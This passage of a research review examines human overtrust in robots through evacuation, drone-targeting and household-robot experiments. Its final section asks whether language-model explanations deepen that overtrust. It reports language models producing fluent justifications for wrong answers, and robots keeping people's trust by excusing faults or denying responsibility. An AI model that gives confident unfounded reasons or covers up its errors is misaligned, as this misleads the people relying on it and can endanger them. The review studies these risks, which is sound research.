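On that assumption, the interval for the humanoid's 20-point advantage is about 6 to 33 percentage points. The real groups may have been smaller, but a gap of this size would be statistically significant with as few as 47 people per robot. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although its exact size is uncertain.

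This study comes closer than the 2016 experiment to showing overtrust, which requires a known fault, a better alternative, and participants who can see both. The robot had admitted two faults. In the 2023 design, participants had practised leaving by an exit of their choice, and the shutdown group's behaviour shows that people could find safety without help. In 2016, only the small dark-room condition came close to meeting these requirements.

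The result also contrasts with the online crowd experiment, in which only 12% of participants followed a robot that had made a detour. In the final VR study, nearly five times that share followed the robot despite two errors and visible danger, and also despite a fleeing crowd if the study kept the escaping bystanders of the 2023 design. More may have followed because they had met the robot in person and spent longer with it. They had also taken nearly all their instructions from it, which may have mattered as much as any belief about its ability.

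Still, about two in five people refused to follow. In the real-building study with 112 participants, who had no visible danger to avoid, about 95% followed a robot to a distant exit. The difference suggests that many people do consider what they can see when deciding whether to follow, though the two studies also differed in other ways.

홍 reports that participants who already liked the robot were more likely to follow it into danger. In the 2023 procedure, participants rated the robot's likability before the emergency, so they could not have adjusted their ratings to justify what they did during it. But people who like the robot may also be more agreeable or more interested in robots. The researchers suggest that stress and a desire for company made people more willing to follow.

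### What the shutdown group rules out

In the baseline condition of the 2023 design, the robot says, "There is an emergency, I will power down," and stops moving. Everyone in this condition of the final study fled or hid. The 59% who followed the robot were therefore unlikely to have been heading that way anyway, or to have had no idea which way was safe. They also can't simply have regarded the emergency as a game in which running into a fire was as good as running out of it, because some of the baseline group would then have done the same.

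The comparison therefore shows that the robot's guidance changed where people went. It does not show why they accepted it.

Participants might have followed the robot because they believed it would keep them safe, which would be overtrust. They might also have thought the researchers wanted them to follow it, or been curious about where it would go, like many people in the online mazes. The last two motives disappear when the robot shuts down, because it is no longer leading anyone anywhere. The shutdown group would therefore have behaved the same way whichever motive led the others to follow the robot.

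The robot's announcement may also have influenced that group, because a guide that confirms an emergency and then switches itself off makes it clear that people must look after themselves. The group's behavior therefore shows what people do when their guide stops guiding them. Finding out what they do by default would require a group that had toured the building without a robot.

Like the 2016 experiment, the comparison can't show whether a human guide or a voice from a loudspeaker would have led as many people past the exits.

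Another missing comparison matters more for judging whether seeing a robot make errors stops people from following it. All three conditions in the 2023 design included the two navigation errors, and 홍 mentions no group whose robot had guided people perfectly. If 62% would have followed a flawless robot, the errors hardly mattered, but if 95% would have, the errors put off more than a third of them. The study shows that most people still followed the robot after two admitted errors, but not that people ignore errors.

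### The humanoid's advantage

Without a flawless robot for comparison, it is also unclear whether the 20-point difference arose because people forgave the humanoid more easily or because they trusted it more from the start. Suppose that 95% would have followed a flawless humanoid and 55% a flawless machine. The errors would then have lowered the share who followed the humanoid by 26 points and the machine by only 6, but more people would still have followed the humanoid.

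Another experiment gives some support to that possibility. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, report that people grew more suspicious of a humanoid that made errors, especially when it was an expressive conversation partner. This is consistent with the evacuation result, because a wary person may still follow a robot if they are frightened or feel they ought to.

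It is also unclear which feature of the humanoid made the difference. The 2022 design compared RoboThespian, a life-sized humanoid with a face, with Emergie, a pair of arms mounted on a Turtlebot, the wheeled base that Booth's team used at Harvard. These robots differ in much more than human-likeness. In any study that compares one robot of each type, size, apparent cost or general polish could also explain the result.

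### Random advice about drone targets

Some of the same researchers had already tested whether people who are unsure follow a robot's judgement instead of their own. In both experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants controlled a simulated armed drone and had to tell enemies from civilians. According to UC Merced's *Study* (2024), the researchers showed them pictures beforehand of innocent civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike.

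In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with an ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said whether it had shown an enemy or an ally and rated their confidence. The robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They never learned whether they had been right.

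| Result | Experiment 1 (135 people in a laboratory) | Experiment 2 (423 people online) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Kept their identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Accuracy before the advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

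Accuracy therefore fell by 18 and 24 percentage points when the robot disagreed. But the robot agreed half the time, and people nearly always kept their answers when it did, so accuracy across all the rounds would have fallen only to about 63% and 53%.

The final accuracy of 41.3% is a little lower than expected from the other figures. If 65% of people's first answers were right and they changed 67.3% of them regardless of which were right, their final accuracy would be about 45%. It should have been higher than that because, according to the paper, people were less likely to change correct answers. With either figure, the drop from 65% is large.

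The drone experiments fit the earlier formula for harmful overtrust, in which a person believes a robot is more reliable than the best alternative when it is less reliable. Random advice is right half the time, while people's own first answers were right 65% to 72% of the time. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.85.

Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were also more likely to change their minds when it disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that participants trusted the robot's competence and were not merely deferring to it. That is plausible, but participants rated its intelligence after the task, and someone who had given way to the robot four times may have rated it highly to justify doing so.

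In the first experiment, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had also been more confident beforehand, averaging 66%, compared with 49% for those who switched. Relying more on advice when unsure is sensible if the adviser is competent, but the participants were wrong to assume that the robot was.

Participants had little chance to discover that the robot was unreliable. It had said that it could be wrong, and Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred a fault because it disagreed with them half the time. But 12 rounds are too few for that to be strong evidence. If the robot had been right 90% of the time and the participant 72% of the time, and their errors had been unrelated, they would still have disagreed in at least 6 of the 12 rounds in about one in six sessions. The drone experiments therefore show how much people trust a robot they know little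 about, whereas the fire and shooting study shows what people do after seeing a robot fail.

Participants showed some signs of taking the decisions seriously. They were less willing to change their answer from ally to enemy than from enemy to ally, which is consistent with a reluctance to kill civilians. But the people at risk were imaginary, and the participants' own safety did not depend on the choice.

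#### Presence and human-likeness

The first experiment compared a life-sized RoboThespian standing in the room with an equally tall projection of it. Physical presence did not significantly change how much the robot influenced people, although it had in the 2011 experiment with books. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that such a human-like robot may have been so persuasive in both forms that presence could add little. For identifications, a sizeable effect in either direction also remains possible, because the 95% interval for the interaction between presence and the robot's feedback runs from −1.44 to 1.20 in log-odds.

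The second experiment used three robots on a screen. When a robot disagreed with them, participants changed their identification in 67.9% of cases with the expressive humanoid, 68.9% with a box-like machine that spoke in the same way, and 65.1% with the same machine when it gave its verdicts only as text. The two speaking robots had a small but statistically significant advantage over the text-only one. The humanoid's body had no apparent added effect, since the speaking box did slightly better.

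The three-point advantage here is hard to compare with the 20-point advantage in the virtual emergencies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people judge whether a robot suits its task. A box with a camera may seem as good as a humanoid at classifying images, but less suited to leading someone through a building. The evacuation participants had also met their robot in person, whereas people in the second drone experiment only saw theirs online.

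People may be more sceptical when the question is openly moral. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, found that participants often questioned whether a machine could understand right and wrong, and that none described following it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But these are participants' own accounts of their reasoning, and people who change their minds because of a robot may not report its influence. The drone task was also mostly about identifying what was in a picture, which many people expect a computer to do well.

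### How far virtual behaviour predicts real behaviour

The most direct test so far supports the use of VR. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated an earlier real-building experiment in a matching virtual building, following a plan registered in advance. In both versions, participants followed a robot to a location and read an article until a fire alarm sounded. The robot then tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit instead of closer, familiar ones. Exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot were closely similar in the real and virtual buildings.

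This makes it unlikely that the headset alone causes people to follow robots. But the physical experiment was also staged, and its participants had no flames or gunfire to avoid, so its close agreement with the VR results does not show that either predicts how people would act in a real fire. Nobody can run a physical experiment in which a robot leads people towards gunfire, so the 59% figure from VR cannot be checked against one.

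Research on evacuations without robots is mixed on whether people behave the same way in virtual tests as in physical ones. *A quantitative comparison of virtual and physical experimental paradigms*, a paper on hostile emergencies, reviews several earlier tests. In a study of smoke in a hotel, people made the same exit choices on a screen as in the building in some scenarios but not in others. Two later studies, one of routes and one of exits, found better agreement between virtual and physical behaviour.

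A September 2026 experiment suggests that people who give a robot similar trust scores may still think about it differently. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) had 28 people work with two patrol robots to protect computer servers from hackers and overheating. Half walked between real campus buildings, while the other half used a copy of the buildings on a screen. Each person did three 15-minute trials. The significant difference the paper highlights in its measurements was in workload, but interviews and participants' running commentary also revealed differences in strategy, understanding of the robots and type of trust.

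With 14 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences in trust, so similar scores would be weak evidence that trust was the same. It is also less relevant to the Merced study than its subject suggests, because participants used a screen without a headset, had robots as teammates rather than guides, and were never in simulated danger.

VR could bias the results in either direction. People who know that the flames cannot burn them risk nothing by following a robot into them, which should inflate the 59%. But a virtual robot may be less persuasive than a physical one. Dallas and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who did not see a robot as a social being at first behaved less trustingly towards it in VR than in reality, although the difference disappeared with exposure. The Merced procedure may reduce this problem because participants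 meet the physical robot first.

Differences between groups are probably more reliable than the 59% itself, because everyone wore the same headset and knew they were physically safe. But the lack of real danger could affect some groups more than others. For example, if people follow a humanoid partly because it is more entertaining, its 20-point advantage could shrink in a real fire.

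## Why seeing a robot fail often does not stop people obeying it

Most participants in the online office abandoned a guide robot after one detour, but in the real corridor, all 13 people who had watched a robot go into the wrong room still followed it. Any explanation of why people keep obeying a faulty robot must also explain why others stop. Aroyo and colleagues noted in 2021 that research on overtrust had no shared framework. Researchers have mostly proposed causes for their own results without testing these causes against one another.

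The table lists seven possible causes, with earlier results that fit each one and results that don't. Several could affect the same person.

| Explanation | Prediction | A result that fits | A result that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority: people defer to a label or official role | Fewer people follow an unlabelled robot | A delivery disguise quadrupled the share of lone residents who let a robot in | Robots labelled as emergency guides still lost about half their users after failing in a maze |
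| Stress: an alarm narrows attention | A fault deters more people when they are calm | The timing of a robot's message made a clear difference only in an emergency | A fault deterred more people in the emergency maze than in the bonus maze |
| Separate skills: getting lost says nothing about knowing the exits | Only errors in the emergency itself deter people | Most people refused to enter the dark room | An ordinary detour cut following from 71% to 24% online |
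| No better guide: people know of nothing more reliable | A fault matters once a good alternative is in view | A detour seemed to cost a robot more followers when a crowd ran the other way | In virtual reality, 59% followed a robot past safe exits |
| Automation bias: accepting the machine's answer saves effort | People check less as successes add up | Many of Salem's participants described acting on autopilot | People in the corridor had only just met the robot |
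| Companionship: people forgive a partner that means well | Likeable robots keep more followers after an error | People who liked the virtual robot followed it more | The corridor robot was a wheeled base with a sign and two arms |
| Demand characteristics: people do what the study seems to require | A fault makes no difference while the task seems to be continuing | The corridor participants had agreed to follow the robot | Only two of six people entered the dark room |

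### Official roles, stress and cooperation with researchers

People who follow a robot because of its role may pay little attention to its past performance. The sign on the corridor robot suggested that the building's managers had put it in charge of evacuations. An earlier mistake would not remove that role, just as a fire warden who gets lost on the way to a meeting room is still the fire warden. Nobody has repeated the experiment without the sign, so the sign's influence is unknown.

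*The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) suggests that people may also obey a robot because it can share the blame, since they feel less responsible for a decision when someone else is involved. This fits the participants in Japan who said they could blame the android for their improper acts. It is less convincing for a fire, because being able to blame the robot would do little to help someone who is trapped.

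According to the stress explanation, frightened people take in fewer cues, so a brightly lit robot with moving arms could distract them from both the exit sign and the memory of an earlier mistake. Ullrich and colleagues think danger may increase overtrust, because people followed the faulty robot in the corridor but not in earlier virtual tests. However, those settings also differed in whether the robot and the researchers were physically present. Participants in the corridor seem to have been more confused than afraid, and Salem's participants threw away a friend's letters when a robot asked them to, although there was no emergency.

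Higher stakes can also make people more careful. Rossi (2020), in *Investigating human perceptions of trust and social cues in robots*, found in experiments that people trusted a robot almost blindly when its errors would have had minor consequences. When more was at risk, people who had dealt with a robot that followed social conventions did not trust its suggestions. High stakes and stress usually occur together in a fire, but they are different, since a person can think calmly about a serious risk.

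Demand characteristics could explain much of the difference between the corridor and the online office. Someone alone at a computer can ignore a robot without disappointing anybody, whereas the corridor participants had met the researchers and agreed to follow their robot. Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of peoples’ personal dispositions and personalities on their trust*, conclude that neither the corridor study nor Salem's house study settles whether people trust faulty robots, because some participants thought everything was staged. Flook, Shrinah and colleagues raise a similar problem with questionnaires in *On the Impact of Different Types of Errors on Trust*, asking whether participants who rate their trust in a robot are really rating the researcher who programmed it.

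Cooperation with the researchers cannot fully explain why participants obeyed the robot. If it did, all of them would have climbed into the dark room, and far more than 59% would have walked towards the virtual flames and gunfire.

### Why a fault may seem irrelevant

A person may also reason that a robot that is bad at finding a meeting room might still be able to find the exits. Whether this justifies following the robot depends on how good the alternative is.

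Suppose a person estimates a robot's reliability in an emergency at 0.98, then sees it take a wrong turn. The estimate would fall to 0.74 if navigation and emergency guidance relied on the same equipment, and stay at 0.98 if they didn't. If the person thinks the probability of shared equipment is *q*, the new estimate is 0.98 − 0.24*q*. When the known exit is safe with probability 0.95, following the robot makes sense only if *q* is below about one in eight. If the best alternative is safe with probability 0.80, that limit rises to about three in four.

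The two explanations therefore reinforce each other. People who know a good exit need to be almost certain that the fault is irrelevant before they follow the robot, but if they doubt the exit, they need only think the fault might be irrelevant. Smoke in the corridor gave participants a reason to doubt the front door.

People are especially likely to copy a machine when they cannot judge the options themselves. In *Contextualized Affective Interactions With Robots*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2021) describe an experiment by Michal Klichowski in which participants had to make an urgent decision in a critical situation and could not tell which action was correct. More than 85% copied a senseless action that they had seen an AI system take.

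People often generalise from one task to another, which weakens the separate-skills explanation. Ullrich and colleagues describe how users who see a machine succeed at one task assume that it can do another, and may dismiss it altogether if it fails at the second. A detour to a meeting room is about as relevant to a robot's emergency knowledge online as in a real building, yet it deterred most online participants from following the robot. The belief in separate skills may have helped the corridor participants justify following the robot, but it does not explain why they relied on that belief and the online participants did not.

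### Three weeks of success after a faulty demonstration

Checking a machine takes effort, and the machine is usually right, so people stop checking. This automation bias can occur without fear or authority. Ullrich and colleagues describe how it can develop into overtrust. Engineers design and test a system for ordinary conditions, where it seldom fails. Each success makes users trust it a little more, until they trust it to do more than it can. They then use it in conditions it was not built for, where it is more likely to fail. For example, a driver might use an autopilot on a winding mountain road.

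To test how trust builds up, researchers asked 110 people to imagine leaving their cat with a feeding robot during a 28-day safari. Each day, participants chose between an entertaining jungle trip and a dull drive to a village where they could check that the cat had eaten. Before leaving, some had watched a video of the robot preparing food correctly and others had watched it fail, and all had read either good or bad customer reviews. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth, and the cat died if the participant did not check in time.

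| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average checks per week | | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

At first, people who had seen the faulty demonstration rated their trust at 3.5, compared with 6.5 for those who had seen a successful one. After a week of reliable feeding, the gap had shrunk to 0.8 points (6.8 and 7.6), and the demonstration had no significant effect on how often people checked.

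Of the 110 cats, 64 died. The death rate was 52% for cats whose participants had seen the faulty demonstration and 64% for the rest. The difference was not significant, but if the groups were about equal in size, its 95% interval runs from roughly −6 to 30 percentage points, so seeing the faulty demonstration may have saved some cats.

These participants may not have overestimated the robot by much. After at least 21 successes in a row, someone who began with no opinion could reasonably put the chance of another success at 22 in 23, or about 96%. They more likely misjudged the risk. Checking every second day would have guaranteed the cat's survival and meant watching only a few boring videos. The average number of checks, spaced evenly, would have saved at least two thirds of the cats, so many people must have gone several days without checking.

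The experiment shows how a fault that people have seen can lose its influence after a run of successes. This is likely to matter for robots that people use every day. It doesn't explain the corridor result, because those participants saw no run of successes between the wrong turn and the alarm. They may have already trusted machines in general, but the experiment did not measure this.

### An attentive robot dog and an expressive humanoid

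Two recent experiments seem to disagree about whether a sociable robot gets away with its mistakes.

In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had 80 students take turns with a robot dog to search an outdoor area for cubes that would help them decipher a coded message. A hidden operator controlled the dog. It found useful cubes for some students, but for others it found only one and otherwise failed. Separately, the researchers varied how attentive it was. The attentive dog followed students during their turns, danced when they found a useful cube and lowered its head when they didn't. The inattentive dog stayed away and ignored them.

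Each student then solved nine visual puzzles, answering after the dog had indicated its choice. The dog was right on the first three, which were easy, and wrong on five of the other six. The researchers counted how often students gave the same wrong answer as the dog.

Students who had worked with an incompetent but attentive dog copied its wrong answers about as often as those whose dog had been competent, but students whose incompetent dog was also inattentive copied it less. The interaction between competence and attentiveness was significant (p = 0.035), although the difference between the two incompetent dogs was borderline (p = 0.05). The pattern was much clearer in the trust questionnaire (p < 0.001). In interviews, 68% of students with the incompetent, attentive dog expressed high trust in its abilities, compared with 30% of those with the incompetent, inattentive one.

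Some students said the dog's social skill showed how sophisticated it was. Others identified with it and saw its failures as like their own. One trusted it because "it made me feel that I could count on it". These answers support the companionship explanation, but nothing was at stake in the puzzles, and the researchers had told everyone that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes. The study also counts against the separate-skills explanation, because the inattentive dog's failure to find cubes made students less willing to accept its answers to unrelated puzzles.

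The humanoid experiment that Ayaz and colleagues described had a different result. For *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) had people talk and make decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid. The participants were 50 men, who each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory, according to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*. Half met a Pepper that gestured, nodded and made eye contact, while the others met one that spoke the same words without moving.

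Each man had three sessions with the robot, which made errors only in the third. In each session he chatted with the robot, then picked the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island and ranked five paintings. The robot argued for a different item and commented on the ranking, and the researchers recorded how often he changed his mind. In the third session the robot also interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with illogical reasons.

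The robot's influence over decisions fell by more than half, and self-reported trust dropped sharply for both versions. The loss of trust was more closely linked to behaviour when the robot was expressive. Brain regions involved in thinking about other people became more active during the expressive robot's errors. Men with higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding, trusted this version less and took its advice less often. The researchers interpret this as wariness towards a partner that has broken a social rule.

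These findings do not show that an expressive robot always loses more influence. Ayaz and colleagues write that errors reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive. The chain linking brain activity, oxytocin, trust and behaviour comes from exploratory analyses. The errors also came last in the main experiment, when participants may have been tired. Further analyses that varied the order gave small but consistent support for the pattern.

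The two experiments are easier to reconcile if the kind of error matters. The dog failed at the search but still behaved like a good partner, whereas Pepper behaved like a bad one by interrupting people and arguing badly. Pepper had also performed well in the first two sessions, while the incompetent dog had performed poorly from the start. Manor and colleagues cite earlier research in which trust fell more when a reliable robot became unreliable than when a robot had failed consistently.

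Pepper also lost influence for the simpler reason that its arguments in the faulty session were illogical, and bad arguments persuade fewer people whoever makes them. The experiment did not test whether people would reject good advice, or advice they could not assess, from a robot that had failed earlier. When people had to decide, they could see Pepper's errors, as they could with the corridor robot's directions to the dark room.

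### How strongly errors reduce trust

Research on robots in general gives good reason to expect a robot's errors to affect how much people trust it. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) combined results published between 1996 and 2010.

| Factor | Average correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Robot's performance, such as reliability and failure rate | 0.34 |
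| All robot characteristics together | 0.24 |
| Environment, including the task and team | 0.11 |
| Characteristics of the person | 0.09 |

These figures come from ten papers. The intervals for the last two rows include zero. Robot attributes such as personality and human-likeness had a weaker association with trust than performance did. In 11 papers with experimental comparisons, the average effect of all factors on trust was 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. *Evolving Trust in Robots*, a later meta-analysis, extends this review to newer findings.

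These averages do not contradict the corridor result, because the 2011 analysis covers trust rather than whether people do what a robot tells them. It included only studies that measured trust directly as an outcome. Salem's participants rated a faulty robot as less trustworthy but still did as it asked. A correlation of 0.34 also means that performance would account for only about 12% of the variation in trust. *A meta analysis of vulnerability and trust in human robot interaction* recommends improving performance particularly where users are unsure how reliable a robot will be, as most people are when they first meet a guide robot.

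Hancock and colleagues also describe SWORD, a robot system that the US military sent to Iraq in 2007 to support combat operations. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to be safe. They could see the danger for themselves and could fight without the robot.

Errors have weaker effects in some experiments. Flook and colleagues ran two laboratory studies with 160 people in total and found that the robot's errors had only a weak effect on trust. The effect did not differ significantly between technical failures and bad decisions.

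The severity of an error appears to matter more than its type. Rossi and colleagues first asked 50 people to rate 20 possible mistakes by a home robot from 1 (small) to 7 (big). Putting a phone in the toaster averaged 6.18, revealing private information to a visitor 6.12, and leaving a pet hamster out in the cold 5.62. Bringing the wrong puzzle piece averaged 2.56.

They then recruited 200 people for an online story about living with a robot called Jace, and analysed answers from the 154 who had paid enough attention. Jace did ten tasks. In one condition it made no mistakes. In the other four it made either small or severe mistakes on the first three and last three tasks, and did the middle four correctly. A fire then broke out in the kitchen. Participants could let Jace deal with it, deal with it themselves, work with Jace, or leave with Jace and call the fire brigade.

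The choices differed significantly between conditions (p = 0.001), with a moderate association (Cramér's V of 0.26, on a scale from 0 to 1). When Jace had made no mistakes, most people chose either to work with it or to let it handle the fire. Most still chose to work with it after six small mistakes, but a large majority did not trust it after six severe ones. Whether the severe mistakes came early or late made no significant difference.

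This is good evidence that people take severe errors into account, even when the robot made them during household chores. But putting a phone in a toaster shows that a robot is dangerous around electrical appliances, which is relevant to a kitchen fire. Participants also decided whether to let a robot fight a fire for them in a story, and a person might refuse that and still follow the same robot to an exit. People who generally believed in the goodwill of others were more likely to trust Jace, which gives the companionship explanation a little support.

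In Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues' *Evaluating people's perceptions of trust in a robot*, six people visited a real house twice a week for three weeks. On either the first or the last day, a humanoid robot revealed their personal information to a visitor and appeared to have left the gas on. On the last day, a red light and an alarm signalled a fire in the garage. Of the three people who saw the errors that day, two trusted the robot to deal with the fire and one chose to work with it. None of the three who saw them on the first day trusted it.

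The researchers conclude that people judge a robot early and that early errors do more damage. This result is very uncertain, because even if timing had no effect, a split of two out of three against none out of three, in either direction, would occur 40% of the time.

### When a fault does change behaviour

A robot's fault can affect people's decisions only if they notice it, and some participants in the maze pilots and the online office did not. Even noticing a fault may not stop people obeying the robot, since people followed the corridor robot after an experimenter had told them it was broken.

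Faults seem to have more effect when they occur in the task at hand, especially if people can see the error as they decide. The dark room and Pepper's bad arguments are the clearest examples. The emergency mazes also fit, since both rounds involved the same task. The errors of Jace and the inattentive dog show that the effect of a failure can also carry over to a different task.

The online office and crowd experiments suggest that a visible alternative also matters. Without one, people who doubt the robot may not know where else to go.

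Studies disagree on whether the effect of a fault fades with time. In the cat experiment, the effect of the faulty demonstration faded within a week, but in Rossi's house experiment, people who saw errors on the first day trusted the robot less than the other participants did three weeks later. The number of successes after a fault may matter more than the time since it, although the house robot also performed flawlessly between the first and last days. People can also get used to errors. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), younger adults' trust in a bathing robot fell when it began making mistakes, then returned to its original level while the mistakes continued. With a feeding robot, their trust stayed low.

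How severe a robot's errors are and how often they happen probably also matter. Naderi and colleagues found that people with positive attitudes to robots tended to excuse a single error, but willingness to reassign work to the robot dropped after two errors.

People may keep following a robot even when these conditions are combined. In the fire and shooting study, the virtual robot had recently made repeated errors and admitted them, and safe exits were available, yet most people followed it.

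### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better test would begin with two groups in a real building. A robot would lead one group directly to a room and take the other through an obvious wrong turn, then direct both to an unfamiliar exit when an alarm sounded. The important measure is the gap between the groups in how many people follow. Further pairs of groups would each change one feature, and a wider gap would support the matching explanation:

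- **Authority:** the robot has no sign, and participants believe it normally delivers post.
- **Demand characteristics:** researchers pay the participants and say the study is over before the alarm.
- **Separate skills:** the earlier error happens during a fire drill, when the robot leads people to a locked door.
- **No better guide:** a glass door with the street visible behind it stands in the other direction.
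- **Stress:** instead of an alarm, a calm announcement asks everyone to leave because the building is closing.

To test whether automation bias or companionship explains why people keep obeying, participants would need more time with the robot. For example, it could guide them successfully for a week after the error, or be attentive to some people and not to others. Researchers should also adjust the basic version of the experiment until some people refuse to follow even a flawless robot, so that they can detect a small effect of the fault.

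These tests need far more people than the 13 per group in the corridor experiment. An experiment needs about 62 people per group to detect a fall from 90% to 70% with 80% power. It needs about 95 per group to show that a fault has this effect in one version and none in another, or 380 people for each explanation tested against the basic version.

Demand characteristics, the cues from which participants guess what researchers want, are the best explanation to test first because they affect the interpretation of almost every laboratory result. Virtual reality is a poor way to test them, since people wearing a headset know that the study is still running. An ordinary fire drill, held when participants think the study is over, might work because workplaces already hold drills and no smoke is needed. If many people who had seen the robot take a wrong turn then declined to follow it, the corridor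 result would mostly reflect cooperation with the researchers. If they still followed it as readily as people who had seen no error, it would be much harder to attribute the result to the laboratory setting.

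## Whether fluent explanations from language models deepen overtrust

The guide robots in the evacuation experiments spoke a few fixed sentences or none at all. A robot with a language model can compose a new explanation for each listener and answer questions about it. The argument that this would deepen overtrust has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People comply more when they hear a reason, even a thin one.
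2. A language model can supply a confident, tailored reason for any instruction, right or wrong.
3. People take fluent speech as a sign of competence.
4. So people will follow a faulty robot more often if it talks well.

The second premise is easy to support, but the evidence for the first and third is mixed. The conclusion is an inference, because there is no known experiment in which a robot using a language model guided real people out of a building.

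### Reasons that make wrong answers more convincing

In the online evacuations, the explanation "because I am a robot" had little effect. More people followed the robot when it claimed, without basis, to know the closest exit, but making that claim longer did not increase the number who followed. The first premise is therefore more plausible if a "thin" reason means one that nobody has checked rather than one with no content.

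Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 US adults eight hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with a reply from a fictional AI system named Theta, which was wrong half the time. The reply included an explanation of up to 180 words, three links to sources, both, or neither.

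| Theta's reply | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Had a follow-up question when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% |

Agreement with wrong answers is so high because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The differences between the rows are more informative than the levels. An explanation raised agreement with wrong answers by 4.6 percentage points without sources and by 8.7 with them. If every response is treated as independent, the first increase could easily be chance (p is about 0.15), but the two together probably are not (p is about 0.006). Explanations also raised agreement with right answers, by 11.0 and 6.5 points. They seem to have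 made people more willing to accept whatever Theta told them.

People did pay some attention to the content of the explanations. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. Agreement with wrong answers was 69.7% when the explanation was contradictory, 83.3% when it was consistent, and about 73% when there was no explanation, so contradictory explanations didn't increase agreement. But the contradictions arose by accident in only three questions, and people may have found those questions easier for other reasons.

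*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a smaller experiment, using problems that participants could hardly check. High-school graduates judged a language model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Each of the five conditions had about 25 people.

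| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| An explanation of why it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| The model's working | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of the working | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |

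The paper defines false trust as the share in the last column and concludes that one-sided explanations and the model's working both increased it. In the table, however, people who saw only the answer had the highest share. The main text reports no significance tests, and with about 100 judgments of wrong answers per condition, even the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided explanations could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12). The results are still compatible with Kim's, because one-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by about 4.

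If a reason persuades an extra share *d* of people to follow a robot instead of taking the best alternative, the average chance of reaching safety changes by *d* × (*r* − *k*), where *r* is again the robot's reliability and *k* is the safety of that alternative. The same persuasive reason can therefore be slightly useful if the robot is reliable but dangerous if it is faulty. Suppose a reason persuades an extra 70 people in every thousand to follow a robot instead of using an exit that is safe with probability 0.95. If the robot is right with probability 0.70, 17 or 18 more people come to harm. If it is right with probability 0.98, about two more reach safety.

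### A spoken reason need not reflect what moved the robot

The experiments support the second premise. To obtain explanations for wrong answers, Kim's team gave ChatGPT the wrong answer and asked why it was correct. ChatGPT produced an explanation for all 12 questions, although the contradictions show that some were poor. *Case-based Reasoning Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Decision Making* (2025), which tested language models on dangerous driving situations, also found that some models gave rich and fluent justifications even when they did not choose the best manoeuvre.

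A language model could also produce excuses for a fault that people have just seen. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimated how people's trust changed after a delivery robot failed and then responded in various ways. If trust was high before the failure, it stayed high with probability 0.74 after a long explanation and 0.67 after an apology with a promise. Denying responsibility was even more effective at keeping trust high, because people blamed something else. This is worrying for evacuation. A wrong turn on the way to a meeting room may be a visitor's only warning that a robot is unreliable, and the robot might remove that warning by making excuses for the turn.

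Fluent explanations could deepen overtrust without anyone intending to deceive, because a robot's language model can be separate from the programs that steer it. One program builds a map from cameras and range sensors, and another plans a route and drives the wheels or legs. The language model receives text, such as a description of the robot's job, the name of its destination and what the visitor has just said, and produces a sentence for the loudspeaker. If the designers don't also give it the map and the planner's reasons, it can only answer a question about the route with the sort of reason a guide would plausibly give.

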